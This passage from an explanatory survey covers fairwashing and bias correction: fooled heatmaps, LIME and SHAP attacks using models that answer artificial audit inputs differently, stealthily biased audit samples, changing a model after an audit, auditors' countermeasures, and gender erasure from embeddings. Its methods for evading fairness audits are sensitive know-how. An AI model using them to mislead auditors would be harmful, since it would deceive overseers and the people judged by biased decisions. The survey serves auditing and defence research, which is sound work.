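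Explanations that sample many points seem harder to fool in general. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image. To get a convincing fake from it, Heo and colleagues had to reduce the model's top-5 accuracy (how often the right answer is among its first five guesses) by about 10 percentage points. Their attacks on the other methods reduced it by about 1 point.

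### The same penalty as a correction

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) had proposed penalising gradients before any of these attacks, to stop models from learning shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not where people will use the model. The paper cites a hospital model that predicted lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma. Asthma actually raises the risk, but the asthmatic patients in the data had received better care.

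In their method, an expert marks the features that should not matter, and training penalises the model's gradients with respect to those features. In the table, p is the probability the model gives to an answer, xⱼ is the feature whose gradient the developer penalises, and λ₁, α and γ set the strength of each penalty.

| | First term: what the model must match | Second term: what the explanation must look like | Starting point |
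|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | True labels: −Σ log p(true label) | λ₁ · Σ(∂ Σ log p / ∂xⱼ)², where the inner sum covers all possible answers and j covers every feature marked irrelevant | An untrained model |
| Dimanov and colleagues | True labels: L, the average of −log p(true label) | α · the average absolute value of ∂L/∂xⱼ, where j is the sensitive feature | A trained model |
| Anders and colleagues | The old model: Σ(new output − old output)² | γ · Σ(new attributions − target attributions)², over all features | A trained model |

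Ross and colleagues add a third term, an ordinary penalty on large weights, which turns out to matter.

The loss used by Anders and colleagues can only reward concealment, because its first term penalises any departure from the old outputs. The losses used by Ross and colleagues and by Dimanov and colleagues are hard to tell apart. Both train the model to predict the true labels, and both add a penalty that is zero if the model's output does not change with the chosen feature. Ross and colleagues square the gradient and Dimanov and colleagues take its absolute value, but this difference is unrelated to the goal, so someone who saw only the training code could not tell whether its author wanted to remove a bias or hide it.

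Matching the true labels doesn't guarantee a correction either. A model may be able to stop using gender with little loss of accuracy if a bank's labels record who repaid a loan. But if the labels record the bank's past approvals, and those approvals favoured men, matching them is much like matching the old model.

Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on data where they had planted a shortcut. In Decoy MNIST, each picture of a handwritten digit has a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training data but is random in the test data. Without the penalty, a network scored 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test. With the penalty applied to the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without squares.

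They also planted a shortcut in a medical dataset by adding iris flower measurements to breast cancer records. An ordinary network classified 92% of test cases correctly, but only 81% once the researchers removed the flower measurements. Networks trained with the penalty were almost equally accurate with and without them. In both experiments, the evidence of a correction is the accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer works.

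### When an honest correction turns out cosmetic

The theorem raises a problem for anyone who uses this penalty in good faith, because the penalty constrains the slope of the model's output only at the training examples. If the shortcut holds in all of those examples, the model can keep using it, as long as its output is flat at each example and changes somewhere in between. The bank's curved formula does this, so its penalty on gender would be zero, and an engineer watching the penalty during training would conclude that the model had stopped using gender.

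But training won't necessarily find such a solution. In Decoy MNIST, the shortcut also held throughout the training data, yet the network switched to reading the digits. Switching was easy because the digit itself gives the right answer. The grey squares also came in ten shades, so to keep using them the network would have needed to learn a curve with many flat steps, which is probably harder than learning the digits.

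Ross and colleagues also made small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two patterns, the only rules that worked, and penalised both. The network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had not found a way to satisfy the penalty while still using either pattern. However, they caution that the penalty was strong enough to make the accuracy figure misleading.

Juyeon Heo, who co-wrote the 2019 study of fooled heatmaps, later tested this problem with Piratla and colleagues in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023). They trained a small network on points with two features and used Ross's penalty to discourage it from using the second. The boundary between the two classes should have been a vertical line. It was nearly vertical beside every training point but curved between them, so the second feature still affected the result. A strong penalty on large weights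 straightened the boundary by making the whole function too smooth to curve between the points.

They proved a similar result for a standard family of smooth random functions. Even if the slope in the unwanted feature is zero at every training point, moving that feature by δ can still change the output by at least an amount proportional to δ. The constant of proportionality shrinks only as the functions become smoother. Ross's third term therefore contributes to the correction, but too much smoothing can stop a model from learning what it should.

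Their alternative is to change the unwanted features during training and require the model to give the right answer anyway. For the credit model, this would mean training on every application twice, once with gender flipped. The curved formula would fail, because it gives different results for the two copies. Heo and colleagues compared this approach with Ross's penalty on a harder version of the decoy digits, in which the decoy fills half the image, and on photographs of skin lesions. Half of the benign lesions in those photographs have a coloured patch beside them, which a model can use as a sign that a lesion is harmless. The figures are percentages correct:

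| Training method | Decoy digits | Benign lesions without a patch | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 | 55.9 | 79.6 |
| Ross's penalty | 72.5 | 67.1 | 63.2 |
| Changed features | 67.6 | 65.4 | 71.7 |
| Both | 96.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 |

On the decoy digits, the penalty removed most of the model's dependence on the decoy, but the model still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Adding changed features brought its accuracy close to what one would expect without a decoy.

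On the skin data, Ross's penalty improved accuracy on benign lesions without a patch by 11 points but reduced accuracy on cancers by 16. Some of the ordinary model's success with cancers may have come from the shortcut, because lesions without a patch were more likely to be cancer. Even so, a hospital would want to know about the 16-point drop before accepting the new model as a correction.

On the decoy digits, the penalised score reveals little about a model. Heo and colleagues found that the typical gradient on the decoy half of the training images was 0.0023 for the model trained with Ross's penalty and 6.7 for a model trained with another version of their changed-features method. The second gradient is nearly 3,000 times larger, yet the two models had similar test accuracy, at 72.5% and 68.1%. The penalty had also reduced the gradients on the digit. Relative to the digit's gradient,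 the decoy's was larger in the model trained with the penalty, at 0.26 compared with 0.05.

Later work tries to make the penalised score more trustworthy. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue that ordinary attributions are a poor training signal, so they train the model both to have robust attributions and to ignore the shortcut. Their method made 20% fewer mistakes on test data than the best earlier methods.

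### When another feature takes over

A penalty can also fail when the model has no flat spots. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) studied penalties on the weights of a linear model, where a feature's gradient is its weight, so a gradient of zero means that the model ignores the feature. The difficulty is deciding which weights to shrink. They assumed that an engineer knows some of the genuine causes of the outcome, but that the rest are mixed up with shortcuts.

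The first experiments used artificial data, for which the right weights were known. If the shortcut was correlated only with the known causes, every penalty worked. If it was also correlated with the unknown causes, the standard penalties failed. One of them moved all the weight onto the shortcut, because it favours models with few features and the single shortcut could replace two genuine causes. The standard penalties also failed when the shortcut was a noisy copy of the outcome.

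One method succeeded in all three cases. It penalises features more heavily when their estimated effect on the outcome is smaller. But the researchers supplied the estimates themselves, using 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which in effect specified the feature to remove. Ross's penalty has the same advantage when an expert marks the right features. This result gives weaker support for using either method when nobody has identified the shortcut.

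Results on real data varied with how closely the shortcut was tied to the rest of the data. In a version of MNIST where colour revealed the answer, a suitable penalty removed the model's dependence on colour. In a language task where negations such as "not" revealed the answer, penalties strong enough to remove the shortcut also made the model's predictions worse. In hospital records, the planted shortcuts correlated so closely with the length of a patient's stay that they were hard to remove with penalties.

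Hong and colleagues did not test Ross's gradient penalty, so their results don't measure how often it fails. Their results are still relevant when the penalty succeeds, because once a model stops using a marked feature, training still favours using anything else that carries the same information. The same substitution can happen inside a network. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a model penalised for encoding an unwanted feature in one direction rebuilds it in others.

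Training the credit model on applications with gender flipped would remove the jump of 1.8 in the log-odds. If the model then relied on occupation instead of gender, it would pass the test that exposed the tax trick, and the bank would still refuse most of the women it refused before.

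## Fair behaviour shown only on the auditor's sample

Retraining a model to shrink one feature's attribution usually changes some of its decisions. A developer who wants to keep those decisions can instead change only what the auditor sees, such as the answers to the auditor's queries or the records the auditor studies.

### Different answers to artificial inputs

LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by running it on altered copies of the input, many of which describe people who could hardly exist. For example, LIME can add random noise to each feature separately, which might produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (*Fooling LIME and SHAP*, 2019) plotted LIME's copies of COMPAS records beside the real ones and found that the two were distributed very differently. A developer can therefore build a model that applies a biased rule to realistic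 inputs and a harmless rule to artificial ones. The model then makes biased decisions about real people, while the explanation mostly reflects the harmless rule.

The researchers hid the most biased rule possible, one that used the sensitive feature and nothing else. They tried this on three datasets:

- COMPAS, with 6,172 defendants and race as the sensitive feature
- Communities and Crime, with 1,994 US communities and the white share of the population as the sensitive feature
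- German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants and gender as the sensitive feature

On the first two datasets, the harmless rule used one or two made-up features unrelated to race. On German Credit, it used loan payments relative to income. The table shows how often the sensitive feature still ranked as most important in records held back for testing.

| | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features |
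|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0% | 16% | 33% |
| Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| German Credit | at most 9% | 15% | not tested |

SHAP was harder to fool because its scores must add up to the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction. This requirement tends to spread credit over several features, including the sensitive one.

Fooling SHAP also changed more predictions on real records than fooling LIME did. The models built to fool LIME matched the biased rule on every test record. Those built to fool SHAP matched it on 91% of COMPAS records, 80% of German Credit records and 75% of Communities and Crime records. The mismatches came from real records that the models had misclassified as artificial.

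Adjusting the settings of LIME or SHAP did little to expose the disguise, but switching methods could, because models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Baniecki and Biecek describe defences that draw the altered copies from closer to the real data, or discard abnormal copies before calculating the explanation. An auditor can also compare an ordinary LIME explanation with one restricted to realistic inputs, since a large difference suggests a disguised model.

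A simple count of real decisions by race would still reveal the biased COMPAS rule, so to hide the bias, a company that expects this check has to control which records the auditor counts.

### Genuine records in the wrong proportions

Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, considered a company that publishes a sample of its records, with the real decisions, as evidence of fairness. Every record is genuine, but the company includes too many approved women and refused men. If it picks them carelessly, the sample may look odd in other ways, such as having too many high earners. Their method reaches the desired approval rates while keeping the sample as close as possible to the full data, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of data points into another.

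In a simulation with 1,000 loan applicants and an approval gap of 20 points, the method picked samples of 200 with a gap below 10 points. A detector then compared the incomes in each sample with those of 200 other applicants. At the company's best setting, the detector flagged about 5% of the samples, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag honest ones. The method also worked on the COMPAS and Adult datasets.

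However, the detector didn't have the decisions for its 200 reference applicants, so it could check whether the sample contained the right mix of people but not the right mix of approvals and refusals.

Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, gave the detector much more information. In their set-up, the company submits a sample, an auditor measures its fairness, and a supervisory authority with access to the full dataset checks whether the sample is representative. When they retested the 2019 method on Adult, only 5 of 10,000 samples passed all seven of the authority's statistical tests. The comparison put the older method at a disadvantage because it aims for a gap of zero and has no option for a smaller, less conspicuous improvement.

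### The nearest dataset that passes

Lafargue and colleagues measured fairness by the disparate impact ratio, the lower of two groups' approval rates divided by the higher. US guidelines commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The invented lender that approves 60% of men and 30% of women has a ratio of 0.5.

The researchers treated manipulation as a projection. Of all the datasets that would pass the audit, the company looks for the one nearest to its real data:

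minimise d(P, Q) over every dataset P with DI(P) ≥ t

Here Q is the real dataset, DI is the disparate impact ratio, t is the required ratio, and d is a measure of distance. If d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the solution is to reweight the real records. For the lender with 50 male and 50 female applicants, one solution shifts the approvals of both groups by the same number:

| | Real records | Weight | Weighted count |
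|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 30 | 0.83 | 25 |
| Men refused | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Women approved | 15 | 1.33 | 20 |
| Women refused | 35 | 0.86 | 30 |

Samples drawn with these weights would show approval rates of about 50% for men and 40% for women, a ratio of 0.8. Their divergence from the real data is only about 0.02. Lafargue and colleagues needed about the same divergence to raise the ratio on the Adult dataset from 0.30 to 0.8. On two tasks where the ratio started near 0.7, the divergence rounded to 0.00.

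If d is the Wasserstein distance, the company changes records instead of weights. It might adjust applicants' features, alter the recorded gender or decision, or replace one record with a copy of another.

### What the tests detected

The authority's seven tests measured the distance between the company's sample and the full dataset in several ways. In most of the tests, the authority drew many random samples of the same size and flagged the company's sample if it was unusually far from the full dataset compared with them. The researchers assumed that the company knew the tests and could keep drawing samples until one passed. The table gives the highest ratio any of their methods reached without failing a test.

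| Prediction task | Real ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income, newer census data | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The company could reach a ratio of 0.8 undetected on three of the seven tasks. Two of these started fairly close to that ratio. On the third, the model flags only about 1% of bank accounts as fraudulent, so a sample of 2,000 contains about 20 flagged accounts. Swapping a few of them changes the ratio a lot but hardly affects the overall distribution.

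Larger samples left less room for manipulation on every task. The Adult dataset had 5,000 records and the others had 20,000, so a 10% sample was 500 people for Adult and 2,000 for the rest. Adult's smaller sample may help explain why the company could raise the ratio much further there than on the employment task, although both started from the same ratio.

The tests also worked better in combination. Methods that altered people's features often did well on Wasserstein distance, but they created records that did not exist in the full dataset. Such a record makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence infinite, so tests that used this measure easily detected these methods. Reweighting real records avoids this problem.

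An authority with the full dataset can calculate the real ratio directly, so the tests mainly help it show that the company submitted a misleading sample. Neither check works if the company has tampered with the full dataset too.

### The same weights as a correction

Several of these techniques began as ways to reduce bias. Lafargue and colleagues cite earlier work that reweighted or transformed training data so that models would learn to make fairer decisions, and they note that a company can use the same techniques to deceive.

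Suppose the lender wants to train its next model on its 100 past decisions. Applying the weights in the table above before training is a correction, because the model will learn from data with an approval gap of 10 points instead of 30, and more women will probably get loans. If the lender keeps its old model and uses the weights only to choose the auditor's sample, it is concealing the bias, because the model will still approve 30% of women.

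As with the gradient penalties, the same code can be used to hide bias or to correct it. An auditor has to find out whether the lender trained the deployed model on the reweighted data, and whether the gap has narrowed among new applicants.

### Changing the model after the audit

A company can also pass an honest audit and then deploy a different model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a company could widen the demographic parity gap in this way. They assumed the company must keep its decisions for everyone the auditor checked but can freely change its decisions for everyone else.

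The company would widen the gap by approving people it had refused in the favoured group and refusing people it had approved in the other group. Let N be the number of such people, B the number of people the auditor can check, and s the size of the larger group. The researchers proved that the company can always widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s, or by at least zero if B is larger than N.

The invented lender has refused 20 men and approved 15 women, so N is 35, and s is 50. Even if the auditor chooses the best 20 people to check, the lender can widen the gap by at least 15/50, or 30 points, which would double it. If the auditor checks all 35, the bound is zero. But a random sample of 35 applicants would include only about 12 of these 35, and the other 23 would let the lender widen the gap by 46 points.

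The bound rises if the auditor's sample must also give a roughly accurate estimate of the original gap, because the auditor can no longer focus on the people whose decisions the company would most like to change. Suppose the auditor checks ten men and ten women, and the gap among them must be within five points of the real one. By the paper's formula, the lender can then widen the gap by 43 points instead of 30. The formula considers only the size of the gap, so the auditor's best sample under this rule shows women ahead by 35 points, although the model favours men by 30. If the sample also had to get the direction right, the same arithmetic would let the lender widen the gap by 55 points.

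These bounds assume that the company can change any one person's decision without affecting anyone else's, but real models are less flexible. In experiments with logistic regression on three datasets, and with a neural network on one of them, the gap widened by less than the bounds allow. With logistic regression on COMPAS, the company had very little room to widen the gap once the auditor checked more than about 50 people.

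In another respect, the theorem understates the problem because it measures the gap in a fixed set of people. A lender will also decide about new applicants, whom a single audit cannot include. The researchers suggest repeated audits and monitoring after deployment to limit the company's options.

### Checking against a second source

Lafargue and colleagues compare dishonest audits to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected test conditions and temporarily met the emissions limits. An auditor can look for such deception by comparing a system's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in ordinary use.

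Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, apply the idea to audits in which the company provides a special interface for the auditor's queries. If the auditor has no other source of information, the company can answer exactly as a fair model would, and more queries will not expose it. The researchers therefore propose checking some of the answers against the public interface that customers use. They mention that other researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. Such a discrepancy is a reason to investigate, though an ordinary fault could also cause it.

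The two sources may not record the same information. A recruitment website might receive a CV without a gender field, for example, while the audit interface asks for gender. The auditor could guess gender from first names, but wrong guesses would create mismatches even if the company were honest. The auditor needs to know how often the guesses are wrong and should raise an alarm only if there are more mismatches than those errors would explain. The error rate must come from an independent source such as a census, because the company could exaggerate it to hide manipulation.

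The researchers simulated such an audit on the Adult dataset with a model whose disparate impact ratio was 0.24. On the audit interface, the company changed about 32% of women's low-income predictions to high-income ones, roughly the minimum needed to appear fair. The auditor guessed gender from names with 94.2% accuracy and checked 127 answers against the public interface, out of a budget of 750 queries. The researchers report a 70% chance of detection. This seems too low, because their own formula predicts about 7 mismatches from an honest company and 43 from this one, a difference large enough to make detection almost certain.

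The method fails if the company can recognise the auditor on the public interface and give false answers there too. Auditors can make this harder by changing their internet addresses and imitating ordinary users.

### Using prior knowledge

An auditor without a second source can still check whether the answers look like those of a model that a company would really use. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and others, 2025) uses the term "auditor prior" for the set of models an auditor can reasonably expect. For example, an auditor might hold private records of which borrowers repaid their loans. A bank's model should predict repayment reasonably well, so if its answers fit those records badly, the bank may have altered the answers.

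Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that an auditor with a private, labelled dataset can detect manipulation, but that such data is costly to acquire. According to Verma and colleagues, an auditor's prior knowledge helps under certain conditions if it is private, but public knowledge leaves the audit vulnerable. A company that knows what the auditor expects can choose false answers that match those expectations.

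An auditor's prior knowledge can also count against an honest company. A lender that has really made its model fairer may have lost some accuracy, as happened with the FairCORELS rule lists on the Adult dataset. If the auditor expects the old model's accuracy, the corrected model's answers could look manipulated.

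## Removing gender and race from text representations

A lender can delete the gender column from its data, but a CV has no such column. Names and pronouns reveal gender, as do hobbies, past jobs and choice of words. Software that processes text first turns it into representations, so researchers have tried to remove gender and race from those. This approach, called concept erasure, transforms representations so that a probe can no longer recover a chosen attribute. Later attempts to edit a language model while it judges job applicants, or to remove its hazardous knowledge, build on the same idea.

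### Projecting out a gender direction

The earliest work used word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector learned from the words that appear near it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word. Differences between its vectors capture relationships. For example, "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The researchers warned that a search engine using this kind of embedding could rank John's page above Mary's for a query about computer science students, even if the pages differed only in the name.

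They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The differences were not quite parallel, so they used the single direction that explained most of the variation. Call it g, with length 1. Their correction has two steps:

- Neutralising removes the gender component from every word that isn't gendered by definition. It replaces the vector w with w − (w · g)g and rescales the result to length 1.
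- Equalising adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" until they differ only along g. A neutralised word such as "babysit" is then equally close to both.

After these steps, every neutral word is equally close to both words in an equalised pair. Bolukbasi and colleagues also described an indirect bias. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction.

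In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender information remained after debiasing. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, ranked by their bias in the original embedding, and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into two groups without gender labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier to predict gender from 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. They ran both tests on the 2016 method and on GN-GloVe, which trains an embedding to concentrate gender in one coordinate that users can then drop. Random guessing would score 50% in every column.

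| | Clustering, before | Clustering, after | Classifier, before | Classifier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (2016) | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The clusters remain because the gender direction contributes little to the similarity of most word pairs. In the Google News embedding, the average size of an occupation's gender component was 0.08. For two words with components of that size, the gender direction contributes only 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to their similarity, on a scale where identical words score 1. After the projection, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods were "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it". A classifier given CVs without explicitly gendered words could still learn to favour the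 vocabulary of male applicants.

They chose the most strongly gendered words, which are the easiest to sort by gender, and did not train a classifier on CVs. Their results show that gender could still be detected in the representations, but not that it would have changed anyone's chances of getting a job.

### Removing one direction after another

If gender is spread over many directions, removing one of them won't be enough. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore let the data choose the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender and then removes the direction that the classifier uses. If the classifier's weights are w, each representation x becomes

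x − (w · x / w · w) w

The method projects each text representation onto the nullspace of the classifier's weight vector w (the set of vectors x for which w · x is zero), so the classifier now gives every input the same score. It then trains a new classifier on what remains, removes that classifier's direction too, and continues until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

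On GloVe, another set of word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions reduced it to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% for ten hand-picked directions taken from word pairs such as "she" and "he". The words also stopped clustering by gender.

With the method applied, even the type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used predicted gender no better than chance. But a small neural network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy. An auditor who repeated the 2019 classifier test would have passed an embedding from which a different classifier could easily predict gender.

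Each round also risks removing something useful. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) tested a probe under conditions that made it as easy as possible to learn only the intended concept. The probe still put some weight on other features, so removing its direction also removes part of those features. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compared 35 rounds with a single projection based on the two groups' averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the embedding less.

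### How LEACE works

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why one projection can be enough. Let x be a representation and let z be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. They proved that these three statements are equivalent:

- x linearly guards z, which means that no linear probe predicts z with a lower loss than a constant guess.
- The average of x is the same for women and men.
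- Every coordinate of x has zero covariance with z.

The result holds for any convex loss, including the logistic loss commonly used to train probes. A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score at the group's average point, and with a convex loss, the average loss over the group can't be lower than the loss at the average score. So if women and men have the same average point, the probe can't have a lower loss than a rule that gives everyone that point's score. If the averages differ, a probe can lower its logistic loss by shifting its weights slightly along the line between them.

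Many transformations make the averages equal, including one that replaces every representation with zeros. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, as measured by the mean squared distance between old and new, among all transformations that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average representation. The formula works in three steps:

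1. Whitening subtracts μ and multiplies by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of x. Afterwards every direction has a variance of 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
2. Projecting applies P, which picks out the component along the line between the two groups' averages in the whitened space.
3. Unwhitening multiplies this component by W⁺, which reverses W. LEACE then subtracts the result from the original x.

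Whitening matters when coordinates are correlated. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Only the first has a different average for women and men. An ordinary projection would set the first coordinate to zero, which is a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second coordinate, the best linear guess at the first from the second. Because the second coordinate has the same average for women and men, the replacement does too, and the mean squared change is only 0.36.

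### Four points that a linear probe cannot separate

Gender can still be recoverable when both groups have the same average. For example, if one group is at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other is at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each point, both groups average (0, 0) and LEACE leaves the data unchanged. A linear probe trained in the usual way does no better than chance, because it gives every point a 50% probability of belonging to either group. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 in the first group and −1 in the second. A small neural network can learn that product, just as one recovered gender from the GloVe embeddings.

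Even a linear decision rule can treat these groups differently. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose coordinates add up to more than 1. It approves half of the first group, the people at (1, 1), and nobody in the second, so the demographic parity gap is 50 percentage points. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns the loss of a probe's scores, while the lender's decisions depend on whether each score exceeds a threshold. The lender's rule would also correctly classify three of the four points by group, although ordinary training would not find it.

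### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

To stop nonlinear probes from recovering an attribute, a method has to match the two groups' whole distributions, not just their averages. The usual benchmark is Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies from the web. A classifier uses a language model's representation of each biography to predict which of 28 professions the person has, and the method tries to erase gender from that representation. Most experiments use BERT, a language model from 2018.

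*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, which searches for a projection that makes the distributions of women's and men's representations as similar as possible. The developer chooses how many of BERT's 768 dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer hides gender better but loses more of the other information. With 50 dimensions, a neural network predicted gender with 54.1% accuracy, barely better than the 53.5% from always guessing the larger group, but accuracy at predicting profession also fell to 54.1%.

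In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) changed the representation more gradually, over many rounds. Each round of their method, Obliviator, reduces a measure of statistical dependence that reaches zero only when the representation contains no information about the attribute, linear or nonlinear. They tested it with several nonlinear probes and reported the result from the most successful one. On this test, the best of the earlier methods they tested left gender or race 8 to 14 points more readable than chance, while Obliviator came close to chance.

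Akbari and colleagues appear to have used stronger probes than the LEOPARD study. In that study, Saillenfest and Lemberger found that KRaM, an earlier erasure method, left gender only 3 points above chance on the biographies. Akbari and colleagues found that KRaM and the other methods they compared left it at least 8 points above chance on the same kind of data. The two teams ran KRaM separately, which could explain some of the difference, but any claim of complete erasure depends on the strength of the probes used to test it.

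Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced the cost considerably. They trained an encoder to compress each representation and a decoder to rebuild it. The decoder also receives the person's gender, so the encoder has no need to pass it on. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ · dependence between the compressed representation and gender

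where λ sets the strength of the erasure. The table compares methods at about the same level of gender accuracy on BERT's representations. The first two rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the others from Simai and colleagues, so small differences between those two sets of results mean little.

| | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
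| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

Simai and colleagues proved that if the decoder reconstructs every input perfectly and the compressed representation is independent of gender, no probe can recover gender from it and all other information is preserved. The proof assumes that the rest of the biography is independent of gender, which is false when some professions employ mostly women. In a simulation, small departures from independence did correspondingly little harm, but real training achieves neither perfect reconstruction nor perfect independence.

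The loss of accuracy also depends on the language model. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator could erase gender from the representations of DeepSeek, a newer and much larger model, with only a mild loss of profession accuracy when it was given the profession labels. They suggest that the loss reflects how a particular model mixes gender with profession, not necessarily a real-world link between the two. But if a representation contains no trace of gender, a classifier that uses it will predict each profession equally often for women and men, so it can't be right about everyone when women and men hold those professions at different rates.

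### Gender that reappears within a profession

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender might be unreadable across a whole dataset but still readable among, say, nurses. LEACE can even create such a difference where there was none. Take an invented dataset with equal numbers of women and men, in which 80% of the women are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and the men are the other way round. Each person's representation has two coordinates: profession (1 for nurses, 0 for surgeons) and gender (1 for women, 0 for men). LEACE sets the gender coordinate to 0.5 for everyone and changes the profession coordinate as follows:

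| | Profession coordinate before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1 | 0.7 |
| Male nurses | 1 | 1.3 |
| Female surgeons | 0 | −0.3 |
| Male surgeons | 0 | 0.3 |

Women and men now both average 0.5, so a linear probe trained on everyone cannot detect gender. But among nurses, a coordinate that was the same for both before the edit now distinguishes women from men. A classifier that identifies nurses by their high scores is also more likely to miss female nurses, whose scores are closer to those of surgeons.

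He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable for linear erasure. If the attribute is associated with the task, no representation can hide it linearly both across the whole population and within each class, unless the representation also loses its linear information about the task. This is because the overall covariance between representation and attribute is the sum of a part from differences within classes and a part from classes having different average representations and different shares of the attribute. If the total is zero and the part between classes is not, the part within classes must cancel it.

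The experiments used images, not text. In the main one, a hospital shares representations of 19,237 chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. It wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. Most patients with a tube also have a collapsed lung. The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TC-LEACE is the researchers' variant of LEACE, which removes the attribute within each class.

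| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tubes among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding tubes among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, with a linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung with a linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, with a score of 0.771. Two other checks did not reveal this. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the erasure. The best attack on all patients scored 0.804, which looked harmless because someone who knew only the diagnosis could score 0.886.

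On photographs of faces, with 85 pairs of attributes and four image models, the average score within a class was between 0.860 and 0.900 after LEACE. Most of this comes from the known weakness of linear erasure against neural networks, which scored about as well without knowing the class. A linear probe that knew the class reached only 0.579 with one of the models. To remove sampling error on the X-rays, the researchers fitted LEACE to the same representations they attacked. A linear probe then scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups. The conflict in the proof is therefore real, but in these tests it exposed much less information than the failure to stop nonlinear probes did.

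TC-LEACE largely preserved detection of collapsed lungs and leaked about as much within each diagnosis as LEACE did. In the nurse example, it would remove the gender coordinate and leave the profession coordinate at 1 and 0, so gender would remain partly readable from profession. This result would suit an employer that wants to recognise female and male nurses equally well, but not one that wants to predict "nurse" equally often for women and men.

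### An unreadable attribute and an independent decision

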